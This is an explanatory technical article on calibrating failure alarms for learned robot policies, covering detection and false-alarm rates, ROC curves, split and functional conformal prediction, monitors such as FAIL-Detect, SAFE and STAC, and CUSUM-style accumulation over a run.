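# Calibrating robot failure alarms between missed failures and false alarms

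## What a robot failure alarm does and how it can be wrong

A robot failure alarm is software that runs alongside a robot's control program, estimates how likely the current attempt is to fail, and raises an alarm when the estimate gets too high. Researchers also call it a runtime monitor or a failure detector. Most recent work pairs it with a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and the state of the robot's joints and gripper into actions. Engineers train the policy on recorded demonstrations instead of programming each movement. The largest policies, vision-language-action models (VLAs), follow written instructions across many tasks.

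These policies still fail often. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector of the same name for VLAs, reports success rates as high as 80–90% on tasks the models had trained on, but only 30–60% on new ones. The failures also vary. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways a single policy failed to put a square onto a peg: the square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at one of several wrong tilts, or never left the table. An engineer can hardly write a separate rule for every case, so most monitors reduce the situation to one number and check whether it is too high.

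### One run through the monitor

A run is one attempt by the robot at a task, such as folding a towel, which Xu and colleagues tried on a two-armed robot. It lasts until the robot succeeds, fails or reaches the time limit. During a run, the robot's policy takes in the latest images, plans a short burst of actions, carries out the first part, and then plans again from fresh images. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, monitored a simulated robot that made a new plan every 0.4 seconds. Their monitor added about 0.12 milliseconds to each plan, so its output was ready before the robot moved.

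The monitor outputs a new failure score at each planning step. A higher score means failure looks more likely, but the score need not be a probability. One version of SAFE adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so the score can rise far above 1 on a long run.

The monitor then compares the score with a threshold, which may stay constant or change over the run. While the towel folds as it should, the score stays below the threshold. If the second fold goes wrong, the score jumps above the threshold and the monitor raises an alarm. The detection time is the first step at which this happens. If the score never reaches the threshold, the run ends without an alarm.

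What the robot does after an alarm is a separate design choice. It can stop, try again, or call a person to take over. Podolinsky and colleagues tried a gentler response on a robot that was about to miss a mushroom it should have picked up. The alarm paused the policy, a correction moved the gripper's camera towards the mushroom, and the policy resumed and grasped it. Stopping can also be the better choice. In an example from *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a robot drops a block barely within its reach. If the run continues, the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Resetting and starting again finishes the task sooner.

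Designers draw the score from a few main sources. Some monitors measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. Xu and colleagues fit a statistical model to observations from successful demonstrations and score new observations by how poorly they fit. Other monitors measure how inconsistent or uncertain the robot's actions are. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the part of each plan that the robot has not yet carried out with the plan that replaces it, because a failing policy's successive plans tend to disagree. Still others use the policy's internal features, the numbers inside the network as it computes the next action. SAFE trains a classifier on these features to tell failed runs from successful ones. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate how much of the task remains, and its score rises as the robot falls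 behind schedule.

### The four outcomes

A finished run has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the monitor raised an alarm at any point and whether the run failed. For example, in a made-up test with 100 failed runs and 100 successful ones, the monitor raises an alarm in 90 of the failed runs and 10 of the successful ones.

| | Run fails | Run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Detected failure: 90 | False alarm: 10 |
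| No alarm | Missed failure: 10 | Correct silence: 90 |

The same alarm setting can cause both false alarms and missed failures. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of contact between a robot and an object. Rising torque with little movement may mean that a part has jammed, but some tasks require the robot to push. A fixed torque limit that doesn't account for the task may therefore interrupt a useful push or let a harmful one continue. Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each.

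Testers can fill in the table because they let every run continue to the end and only record the alarms. When an alarm stops a robot in real use, nobody sees whether the run would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues got around this in simulation, where, unlike with a physical robot, they could save the state of the robot and its surroundings and replay from the same moment with and without an intervention.

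The label "success" is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Xu and colleagues found that when they changed the conditions of a task, some runs reached the goal but were slow and jittery, and they suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. If the alarm went off during such a run, relabelling the run would turn a false alarm into a detected failure without any change to the monitor. The table leaves out timing, so an alarm that comes after the robot has dropped the hammer counts as much as one that comes before.

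### The rates

Several measures can be calculated from the four counts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, lists the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy among the standard measures, but uses their statistical names.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true positive rate, TPR) | Detected failures ÷ all failed runs | 90/100 = 90% |
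| False-alarm rate (false positive rate, FPR) | False alarms ÷ all successful runs | 10/100 = 10% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Correct silences ÷ all successful runs | 90/100 = 90% |
| Precision | Detected failures ÷ all alarms | 90/100 = 90% |
| Base rate (b) | Failed runs ÷ all runs | 100/200 = 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of detection rate and true negative rate | (90% + 90%)/2 = 90% |

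Four of these happen to be 90% because the numbers are round, but they are shares of different things. The detection rate is the share of failed runs that set off the alarm, and it matters to someone who wants to know how many failures the alarm will miss. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it matters to someone who has just heard an alarm and must decide whether to believe it.

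Precision also depends on the base rate of failures, which testers usually choose. Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated their monitor in simulation on 600 runs, half of them failures. *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks for its real-robot tests. A robot at work may fail much less often, which would lower precision even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

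Balanced accuracy gives failed and successful runs equal weight however many there are of each, unlike plain accuracy, which is the share of all runs that the monitor gets right. If 95 runs in 100 succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it detects no failures. Since balanced accuracy is an average, it doesn't show how well a monitor does on each kind of run. A monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 19% false-alarm rate has the same balanced accuracy, 90%, as one with an 81% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, though the two would be very different to work beside.

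### Moving the threshold

With a constant threshold, one crossing is enough to raise an alarm, so only the highest score in a run decides whether the run has one. Suppose that five failed runs have peak scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and five successful runs have peak scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Failures detected | Failures missed | False alarms |
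|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.28 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 2 |

Each step down the table removes one missed failure and adds one false alarm. No threshold avoids both errors, because the score is higher for one successful run (0.6) than for two of the failed runs (0.5 and 0.3).

Only a better score can reduce missed failures and false alarms at the same time. For example, if the monitor also took account of the robot's grip, the failed run at 0.3 could move up to 0.65 and the successful run at 0.6 could move down to 0.35. A threshold of 0.45 would then detect all five failures and raise no false alarms. Real scores rarely separate failed and successful runs this cleanly.

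The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point per threshold. The original scores give 60% detection at 0% false alarms, 80% at 20%, and 100% at 40%. A better score moves the curve towards the top left corner, where the monitor detects every failure and never interrupts a good run.

The area under the curve, or AUC (some papers write AUROC), summarizes the curve in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. The ten runs above form 25 such pairs, and the failed run scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

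The example with 200 runs gives one point on a ROC curve, 90% detection at 10% false alarms. This point alone does not determine the AUC, which could be anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99 depending on the rest of the curve.

### Ranking runs well and knowing the error rate

AUC measures discrimination, meaning how well the score ranks failed runs above successful ones. But when a robot is working, its alarm uses a single threshold, so *SAFE* and *Foresight* (2026), another study of failure detection, report both AUC and balanced accuracy at a chosen threshold.

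A monitor's AUC can give quite a different impression from its rates of missed failures and false alarms. In simulation, the monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.909 for telling failed runs from successful ones, but with the false-alarm rate held at 5%, it detected only 64% of the failures by the end of the run. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading a policy's internal features. The AUCs were 0.991 and 0.988, yet the first monitor raised half as many false alarms as the second. When the scores of failed and successful runs barely overlap, the false alarms come from a few unusual successful runs, which hardly affect the AUC.

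Calibrating a failure alarm means finding a threshold that gives a known error rate. In machine learning, a model is also commonly called calibrated when its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance of failure do fail. A failure alarm does not need to be calibrated in this second sense, and its score can be on any scale, as long as the designer knows how often a successful run will cross the threshold.

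A monitor can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. In the ten-run example, suppose a new lamp in the workshop makes every image look slightly odd and raises every score by 0.3. The order of the runs doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.88. But if the threshold stays at 0.45, the monitor raises an alarm in four of the five successful runs instead of one.

Calibration also doesn't ensure that a monitor can tell failed runs from successful ones. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs would have the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would detect only 5% of failures.

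To calibrate a threshold, the designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and computes the threshold from a calibration set, a collection of recorded runs with known outcomes. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses the ranked scores of those runs. The robot's actual false-alarm rate can still miss the target. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated training, calibration and testing 14 times, holding back different tasks or data. One common conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of the repetitions on tasks the monitor had trained on, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on new tasks.

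## Setting the threshold from successful runs

To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, a designer has to know how high the failure score rises during successful runs. The designer can't learn this from recordings of failed runs.

Successful runs are also easier to collect. Developers normally test a policy before deploying it, and Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, takes the calibration set from the successful runs in those tests. A good policy produces few failed runs. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, ran a VLA called π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and had 1,878 successful runs and 58 failed ones for testing monitors. On a physical robot, one of Xu and colleagues' towel-folding policies failed in 2 of 50 runs.

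Even a large collection of failures may not include the next kind to occur, and Xu and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on particular failures may not recognise a new kind. Examples of dropped objects, for instance, may do little to help it spot a badly folded towel. Failed runs can still help to build the score, as in *SAFE*, which then sets the threshold from successful runs alone.

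### The ranking rule

Split conformal prediction keeps the runs that train the failure score apart from the runs that calibrate the threshold. For a constant threshold, the designer takes these steps:

1. Collect M successful runs that played no part in building the score, and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these M peak scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the significance level α, which is the false-alarm rate to accept.
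4. Compute k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Use the k-th lowest peak as the threshold.

Suppose the designer has 19 successful towel folds and accepts false alarms in 10% of successful runs. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th lowest peak, which is the second highest. If the two highest peaks are 0.61 and 0.74, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score goes above 0.61.

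To see why this works, suppose the robot folds another towel successfully, and we sort its peak score with those of the 19 calibration runs. If the new run is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. The run raises an alarm only if its peak is above 0.61, which puts it in the top two. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

The same argument works for any number of runs. A new successful run raises an alarm only if its peak is higher than at least k of the M calibration peaks. It must then land in one of the places from k + 1 to M + 1 in the combined list. There are M + 1 − k such places out of M + 1, so:

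chance of a false alarm = (M + 1 − k) / (M + 1) = 1 − k / (M + 1) ≤ α

The last step holds because k is at least (M + 1)(1 − α). Tied scores can only lower the chance of a false alarm, since a score equal to the threshold doesn't raise an alarm. Without ties, the false alarm rate falls short of α by less than 1/(M + 1), so it is close to α when M is large.

The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. A new camera position or a different task can break this assumption. The proof doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution or to be good at recognising failure.

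The rule also uses one number per run because, as Agia explains, whole runs can be interchangeable but the steps within a run aren't, since what a robot sees and does at one step depends on the steps before it. The rule uses the run's peak because the peak alone determines whether the run has an alarm.

### A threshold that changes over the run

Some parts of a task produce higher scores than others even when the run is going well. Rao and colleagues found that π0.5 was often uncertain which of several actions to take near physical contact, for example when closing the gripper on a mug. A constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp may be too high to detect a failure afterwards.

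Functional conformal prediction solves this by giving each moment its own threshold. Xu and colleagues use it in their monitor, FAIL-Detect, and *SAFE* follows the same method:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups, A and B.
2. Average the scores of group A at each time step t to get a mean curve, μ(t).
3. Use group A to choose a scale, s(t), which is larger at times when normal scores vary more.
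4. For each run in group B, compute (score − μ(t)) / s(t) at every step and keep only the largest value. This is the run's largest scaled deviation.
5. Sort these deviations and apply the ranking rule to them. Call the chosen value h.
6. Set the threshold at each time to μ(t) + h × s(t).

Here is a made-up example with three moments in a towel fold and h = 2:

| | Reaching | Grasping | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|
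| Mean score, μ(t) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Scale, s(t) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scores of one run in group B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Scaled deviations of that run | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

This run contributes its largest scaled deviation, 1.5, to the ranking. Its score of 0.95 during the grasp is acceptable because grasping often produces high scores. A score of 0.8 during the fold would raise an alarm. A constant threshold would have to be at least 0.95 to avoid a false alarm on this run, so it would miss the score of 0.8 during the fold.

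The proof is nearly the same as before. A new run crosses the threshold at some point exactly when its largest scaled deviation is greater than h, so each run is again represented by a single number. Because the mean curve and the scale come from group A alone, the new run's number is equally likely to have any rank among those of group B, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α. A poor estimate of the mean curve doesn't weaken this bound, though it can make the threshold less useful for detecting failures.

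Xu and colleagues tried two scales. One is constant, which keeps the threshold the same distance above the mean curve. The other varies with the largest deviation from the mean at each time step, after leaving out the most extreme runs in group A so that a single odd run doesn't raise the threshold. They used the varying scale in all their simulations and the constant one in most of their tests on a physical robot. The formula printed in their appendix subtracts the score from the mean, but an upper threshold needs the mean subtracted from the score, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

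Rao and colleagues examine another difficulty, caused by runs of different lengths. A simulator usually ends a successful run as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until the time limit. To compute the mean curve, designers often extend the shorter runs by repeating their last score. The later part of the threshold may then depend entirely on repeated scores. In the LIBERO tests with π0.5, 53% of failed runs lasted longer than the longest successful calibration run, and 16% of all planning steps in failed runs came after that point.

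In this late period, the bound can still hold for successful runs if the designer extends old and new runs in the same way. Rao and colleagues argue that the calibration runs and the run in progress are no longer exchangeable. That is true of a stalled run, but the bound never covered failed runs. The practical drawback is weaker detection, because the threshold is least informative when a stuck robot is using up its remaining time. Rao and colleagues instead use a constant threshold on a running total, which doesn't require runs to be aligned by time step.

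### FAIL-Detect, SAFE and STAC

The ranking rule accepts any score, so monitors that use it can look for quite different signs of trouble.

FAIL-Detect looks for unfamiliar observations. Its most successful score comes from a neural network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. At each planning step, the network transforms the newest observation, and the score is the squared distance between the result and the centre of that distribution. The score should be low for familiar observations and tends to be high for unfamiliar ones.

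Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others. In simulation, it ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons. With α at 5% and the best score picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These averages somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because a designer has to choose a score before seeing the test results.

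SAFE instead uses the policy's internal features from the last layer of the VLA, just before the model converts them into actions. Besides the version that adds up a separate number for each step, SAFE has one that keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Both learn from runs labeled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

For its LIBERO experiments, *SAFE* used 10 tasks with 50 runs each and set aside three to test how well the monitor generalised. It trained the score on 60% of the runs from the other seven tasks, then used the successful runs among the remaining 40% to calibrate a time-varying threshold. Such a threshold suits the version of the monitor that adds up its outputs, because the total grows even during a successful run and the threshold can grow with it.

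STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) checks whether a policy's successive plans agree. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced it, and Agia gives the proof of its false-alarm bound. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out 8 and then plan again. The last 8 actions of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should be similar. But two plans can differ harmlessly, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the two groups.

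STAC's score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run. A distance can't be negative, so the total never falls and its final value is its highest. Agia can therefore rank the final totals of the successful runs and use one constant threshold. A total that crosses the threshold stays above it until the end, so a bound on the final total covers the whole run.

A running total, however, depends on how long the run lasts as well as on how erratic the plans are, so a slow but successful run may cross the threshold. Failed runs that continue to the time limit also have longer to build up a high total, so a high detection rate may partly reflect their length. *SAFE* gives an extreme example from the LIBERO simulator, where every failed run lasts the full time and successful runs end sooner, so a monitor that only counted elapsed time could separate the two perfectly.

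STAC also requires more computation. When Xu and colleagues reproduced it, they sampled 256 plans per step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's leading score. They left STAC out of their physical-robot tests because it was too slow.

### What the bound covers

Because the theorem covers only false alarms, detection rates can vary widely. Rao and colleagues calibrated every monitor for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured how many failures each one detected. With π0.5 as the policy, STAC detected 90% of failures on LIBERO but only 6% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. On RoboCasa the policy carried out each plan in full before making another, so STAC had no overlap between plans to compare.

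At a false-alarm rate of α = 10%, a robot would needlessly stop about 20 of every 200 runs that would have succeeded. Precision, the chance that an alarm is right, also depends on the base rate b, so α = 10% does not mean that an alarm has a 90% chance of being right.

The 10% bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, because the proof treats both the calibration runs and the new run as random. In practice, the designer collects one set and keeps the threshold computed from it. That threshold has a fixed false-alarm rate, which may be above or below 10%. Agia makes the same point about STAC, whose measured rates did not exactly meet the bound in a limited number of repetitions.

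The possible variation in the false-alarm rate follows from the ranking rule. With 50 calibration runs and α = 10%, k = ⌈51 × 0.9⌉ = 46, so the threshold is the fifth highest peak. Its false-alarm rate is the share of all possible successful runs that would have a higher peak. If the runs are independent and scores don't tie, the same share calculated for any one calibration run's peak is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The fifth highest peak has the fifth smallest share, so the false-alarm rate varies like the fifth smallest of 50 independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

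That number follows a Beta(5, 46) distribution, with a mean of 5/51, or 9.8%, and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. There is a 43% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and an 11% chance that it is above 15%. There is also about a 10% chance that it is below 5%, in which case the threshold is higher than it needs to be and the monitor may miss failures that a lower threshold would have caught.

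A designer who wants more assurance from the same 50 runs can choose a higher threshold. Setting it at the second highest peak instead of the fifth highest reduces the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% from 43% to about 3%. The average false-alarm rate falls to 3.9%, but the monitor will usually detect fewer failures.

### How many runs to collect

More calibration runs reduce the variation. The table shows the effect for α = 10% and the smallest α that each number of runs can support.

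| Successful runs, M | Peak used as threshold | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Smallest possible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th lowest | 10.0% | 6.5 points | 5% |
| 50 | 46th lowest | 9.8% | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 99 | 90th lowest | 10.0% | 3.0 points | 1% |
| 199 | 180th lowest | 10.0% | 2.1 points | 0.5% |
| 999 | 900th lowest | 10.0% | 0.9 points | 0.1% |

Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many runs. Collecting them is quick in simulation, where Xu and colleagues could use several hundred successful runs per task, but slow on a physical robot that someone has to reset each time.

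The last column comes from the ranking rule. The rank k can't be larger than M, because the calibration set has only M peaks, so α must be at least 1/(M + 1). A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 successful runs, and a target of 1% needs at least 99. With fewer runs, the only threshold with the stated bound is infinity, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

A threshold set from the minimum number of runs depends heavily on chance. With 99 runs and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest peak in the set. The false-alarm rate averages 1% across such sets, but any particular set has a 14% chance of a true rate above 2%. One unusually bumpy success can also push the threshold far above the other runs' peaks.

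### A test under matched conditions

Rao and colleagues tested the rule in conditions close to those the theorem assumes. They ran four policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, VLA-JEPA and SmolVLA) on both LIBERO and RoboCasa. All four use flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into an action. The study's new score measures how much the path from noise to action bends. A policy that is certain of its action should follow a nearly straight path.

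Every monitor in the comparison passed its score through the same running total, known as CUSUM (cumulative sum). At each planning step, CUSUM adds the latest score and subtracts the score's normal average plus a small allowance. If the result would be negative, the total resets to zero. A persistent rise in the score therefore accumulates, while a brief spike soon fades from the total.

For each calibration, the researchers drew 50 successful runs at random, found the peak CUSUM value in each and used the 46th lowest as the threshold. They measured false alarms on the other successful runs from the same policy and benchmark. They excluded every run used to train any of the monitors, and repeated the experiment five times.

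Across 112 combinations of policy, benchmark and monitor, the median false-alarm rate was 9.7%, and the middle half of the results lay between 9.5% and 10.0%. These rates are close to the theoretical average of 9.8%, even though the monitors produce very different scores.

The 112 results vary by only half a percentage point, much less than results from individual sets of 50 runs would, which suggests that each is an average over many calibration draws. They support the average rate but don't show how far one calibration set might stray from it. A team with a single set of 50 runs should still expect a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

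### Where practice departs from the theorem

Small changes to the procedure can invalidate the ranking argument. One common change is to leave out the "+ 1" and use the value below which a share 1 − α of the calibration peaks fall. With 50 runs and α = 10%, this selects the 45th lowest peak instead of the 46th, and the average false-alarm rate rises from 9.8% to 11.8%. With 10 runs, it selects the 9th instead of the 10th, and the rate doubles from 9.1% to 18.2%. The difference is negligible with 1,000 runs.

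*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses this uncorrected value and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate. Its monitor tracks objects and the relations between them, so it can detect a misplaced cup even if the robot's movements look normal. At α = 5%, it flagged between 0.2% and 3% of the steps in normal runs. These percentages can't be compared directly with α, because the theorem concerns whole runs, and one flagged step is enough for a false alarm. If every successful run had 100 steps and the monitor flagged one step in each, it would flag only 1% of steps but interrupt every successful run.

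Rolland and colleagues also found that their two scores worked best at very different values of α. One did best between 5% and 15%, while the other became competitive only between 85% and 99%. Few operators would accept false alarms in 85% of successful runs, so at such values α is effectively a tuning parameter. The researchers recommend reporting the calibration as a design choice in its own right.

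Setting the threshold on the same runs used for training causes a less visible problem. A network may give the successful runs it trained on unusually low scores because it has partly memorised them. Suppose scores peak around 0.1 in those runs and around 0.3 in new successful runs. A threshold of 0.12 would look safe on the old runs but raise an alarm in almost every new one. FAIL-Detect avoids this by training its score on human demonstrations and calibrating the threshold on separate runs by the policy.

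*SAFE* also keeps its training runs separate, but it uses the same held-out runs to choose the monitor's settings and to calibrate the threshold. The chosen settings may suit those runs by chance, in which case new successful runs would score a little higher and cause more false alarms than α allows. Choosing among a limited number of settings should cause far fewer extra false alarms than training on the held-out runs would. The size of the effect is unclear because *SAFE* tested its calibrated thresholds on tasks outside the calibration set, and the change of task can also raise the false-alarm rate. Using a third group of runs only for calibration would rule out this effect.

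Rao and colleagues take a similar shortcut when they estimate the normal average and spread for CUSUM from the same 50 runs that set the threshold. Strictly, this breaks the symmetry between old and new runs, but the effect seems negligible here, judging by the measured rates. Only the average and spread are estimated from the reused data, and a typical set of 50 successful LIBERO runs with π0.5 provides about 775 scores for estimating them.

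The theorem also doesn't cover an average of several thresholds, because the average is not a ranked value from one set of runs. Suppose that 10% of successful runs exceed 0.4 on an easy task and 10% exceed 0.8 on a hard one, and the designer uses the average, 0.6, for both. If no successful run on the easy task exceeds 0.6 but 40% do on the hard task, the overall false-alarm rate is 20% when the tasks are equally common. The designer could get one threshold with a valid bound by pooling the runs in the proportions expected in use and ranking them together. The 10% bound would then hold for the mixture, but the rate on each task could still be higher or lower.

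A calibration set can be too small to guarantee the stated α. In their physical-robot tests, Xu and colleagues set α to 5%, which requires at least 19 runs in the group that determines h. They had between 12 and 23, and five of the eight test settings had fewer than 19. With 12 runs, even using the largest deviation in the group only bounds the false-alarm rate at 1/13, or 7.7%. Their description also uses the plain 95% value without the "+ 1" correction, which can lower the threshold further. The experiments are still useful measurements of FAIL-Detect's performance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate in those five settings.

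A bound on one monitor's false alarm rate doesn't extend to a system that combines it with another monitor. Agia pairs STAC with a vision-language model that uses video of the robot to assess whether it is making progress, and the system raises an alarm if either monitor does. The pairing catches confident mistakes that STAC would miss, but it also raises more false alarms. In a simulated box-closing task, STAC alone raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs, the vision-language model (GPT-4o) in 9%, and the two together in 13%. The combined rate can be as high as the sum of the separate rates, here 15%. A designer can get a single bound by combining the outputs into one score and calibrating that, or by dividing the allowed false alarm rate between the monitors, for example 5% each for a total of 10%, provided that both have scores to calibrate.

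## Alarms over the course of a run: repeated checks and detection time

Checking one monitor repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm during a run, much as combining two monitors does. The score can cross the threshold at any planning step, and one crossing is enough to stop the robot.

### How errors add up over the steps

Suppose that the score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each step of a successful run, and that the steps are independent. The run stays free of alarms only if every step does, so over n steps:

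chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 10% for 10 steps, 39% for 50, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. To hold a 100-step run to 5%, the designer would have to reduce the chance per step to about 0.05%.

Steps in a real run aren't independent, because successive camera images are nearly identical. A score that is too high at one step tends to stay high for the next few, so crossings come in clusters. At 1% per step, a 100-step run has one crossing on average. If crossings come in clusters of five, there is an average of one cluster for every five runs, and if the clusters start at random, about 18% of runs contain at least one. With clusters of 20, the figure drops to about 5%. A regular pattern instead raises the share of runs with a false alarm. For example, if the score crosses the threshold for one step whenever the gripper closes, every successful run has a false alarm.

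Individual limit crossings can be poor evidence of failure, as *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) shows. A policy called ACT controlled a simulated two-armed robot with 14 joints, and a monitor set a speed limit for each joint at the 99th percentile of recorded changes between actions. Checking all 14 limits at every step, the monitor counted an average of 37 violations per run. The policy failed in 19 of 50 runs, but the number of violations distinguished failed from successful runs with an AUC of only 0.52, about the same as guessing.

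### Rates per run and per hour

A per-step error rate therefore doesn't determine how often the robot will stop. The α in the ranking rule is already a rate per run.

Operators, however, notice how many alarms they get per hour. If 10% of successful runs trigger a false alarm, a robot that completes 30 successful runs an hour stops needlessly about three times an hour, and one that completes 180 stops about 18 times. Some robots, such as those that drive continuously, have no separate runs. A monitor that checks every 0.4 seconds, like that of Podolinsky and colleagues, makes 9,000 checks an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate per check would mean about 90 threshold crossings an hour.

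*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of warnings about low blood pressure during surgery, limited unmatched alerts to 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50 per hour. For each limit, it chose the threshold that caught the most episodes.

An hourly rate also depends on what counts as one alarm, because a score that hovers around the threshold may cross it many times in a minute. The blood pressure study tried hysteresis, a rule that switches an alert off only when the score falls below half the level that switched it on. *CUSP* (2026), which introduced a hazard monitor for off-road robots, resets the monitor after each alarm and counts the whole episode once.

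### Combining scores over time

The simplest monitors, such as FAIL-Detect, use only the latest score. They can react at once, but a single odd image can set them off. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that FAIL-Detect's score raised false alarms in most successful runs when it was used one step at a time. Summing the scores from several recent steps greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Their comparison used a separate threshold for each step, which does not bound false alarms per run. A jumpy score would instead raise a threshold set by the ranking rule, causing more missed failures.

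Another option is to raise an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for several consecutive frames. Ahmed and colleagues do this, and in one of their examples they require three frames, which delays the alarm by at least two frames. They choose the threshold by counting how many successful runs would have a false alarm under this multi-frame rule, so the false alarm rate is per run.

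A sliding window adds up only the last w scores. A longer window smooths out more noise but takes longer to fill with high scores after something goes wrong. Römer and colleagues found that longer windows mostly made detection more accurate but slower, and that the best length varied widely between scores.

Accumulating scores over the whole run, as STAC does, keeps early scores in the total until the end. In the same experiments, this sometimes improved accuracy but made detection much slower. It did far better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, and Römer and colleagues conclude that it detects failed runs mainly by their length.

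Relying on length also makes the alarm late. Suppose every step of every run adds about 1 to the total, successful runs take at most 60 steps, and the time limit is 100 steps. A threshold of 60 then catches every stuck robot, but only at about step 61, when any successful run would have ended.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, the running total that Rao and colleagues used, forgets old evidence gradually. Its update at each step is:

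Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

Here zₜ is the latest score, measured in standard units from its normal level, and k is a small allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when Cₜ reaches a limit h.

The table compares a brief spike with a mild but lasting rise, for k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: score, z | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
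| Spike: total, C | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Lasting rise: score, z | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lasting rise: total, C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The lasting rise causes an alarm at step 4 and the spike never does. A single-step threshold of 2 would give the opposite result.

Gupta proposes a version for VLAs that counts unusual steps and ignores how extreme they are. It first turns each score into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as the current one. The update is then:

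Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 1[pₜ < α] − α)

The term 1[pₜ < α] equals 1 if the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. With α = 5%, an unusual step (one with a p-value below α) adds 0.95 to the total, and an ordinary step subtracts 0.05. It takes 19 ordinary steps to cancel one unusual step, while three unusual steps in a row raise the total from 0 to 2.85.

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h, but Gupta gives no value for h and reports no results for this detector. Choosing h is difficult because a share α of steps should look unusual even in a normal run, so the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. The total has no tendency to return to zero, and its peak tends to grow with the length of the run, so a limit that suits 50-step runs may be too low for 500-step runs. Subtracting somewhat more than α at each step would reduce this problem.

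Rao and colleagues applied the ranking rule to CUSUM peaks, which gives a limit with a bound per run. *CUSP* keeps k the same everywhere and sets h for each site from a short warm-up drive. Nobody has to label the drive, but because it is short, it contains few of the rare peaks that cause false alarms.

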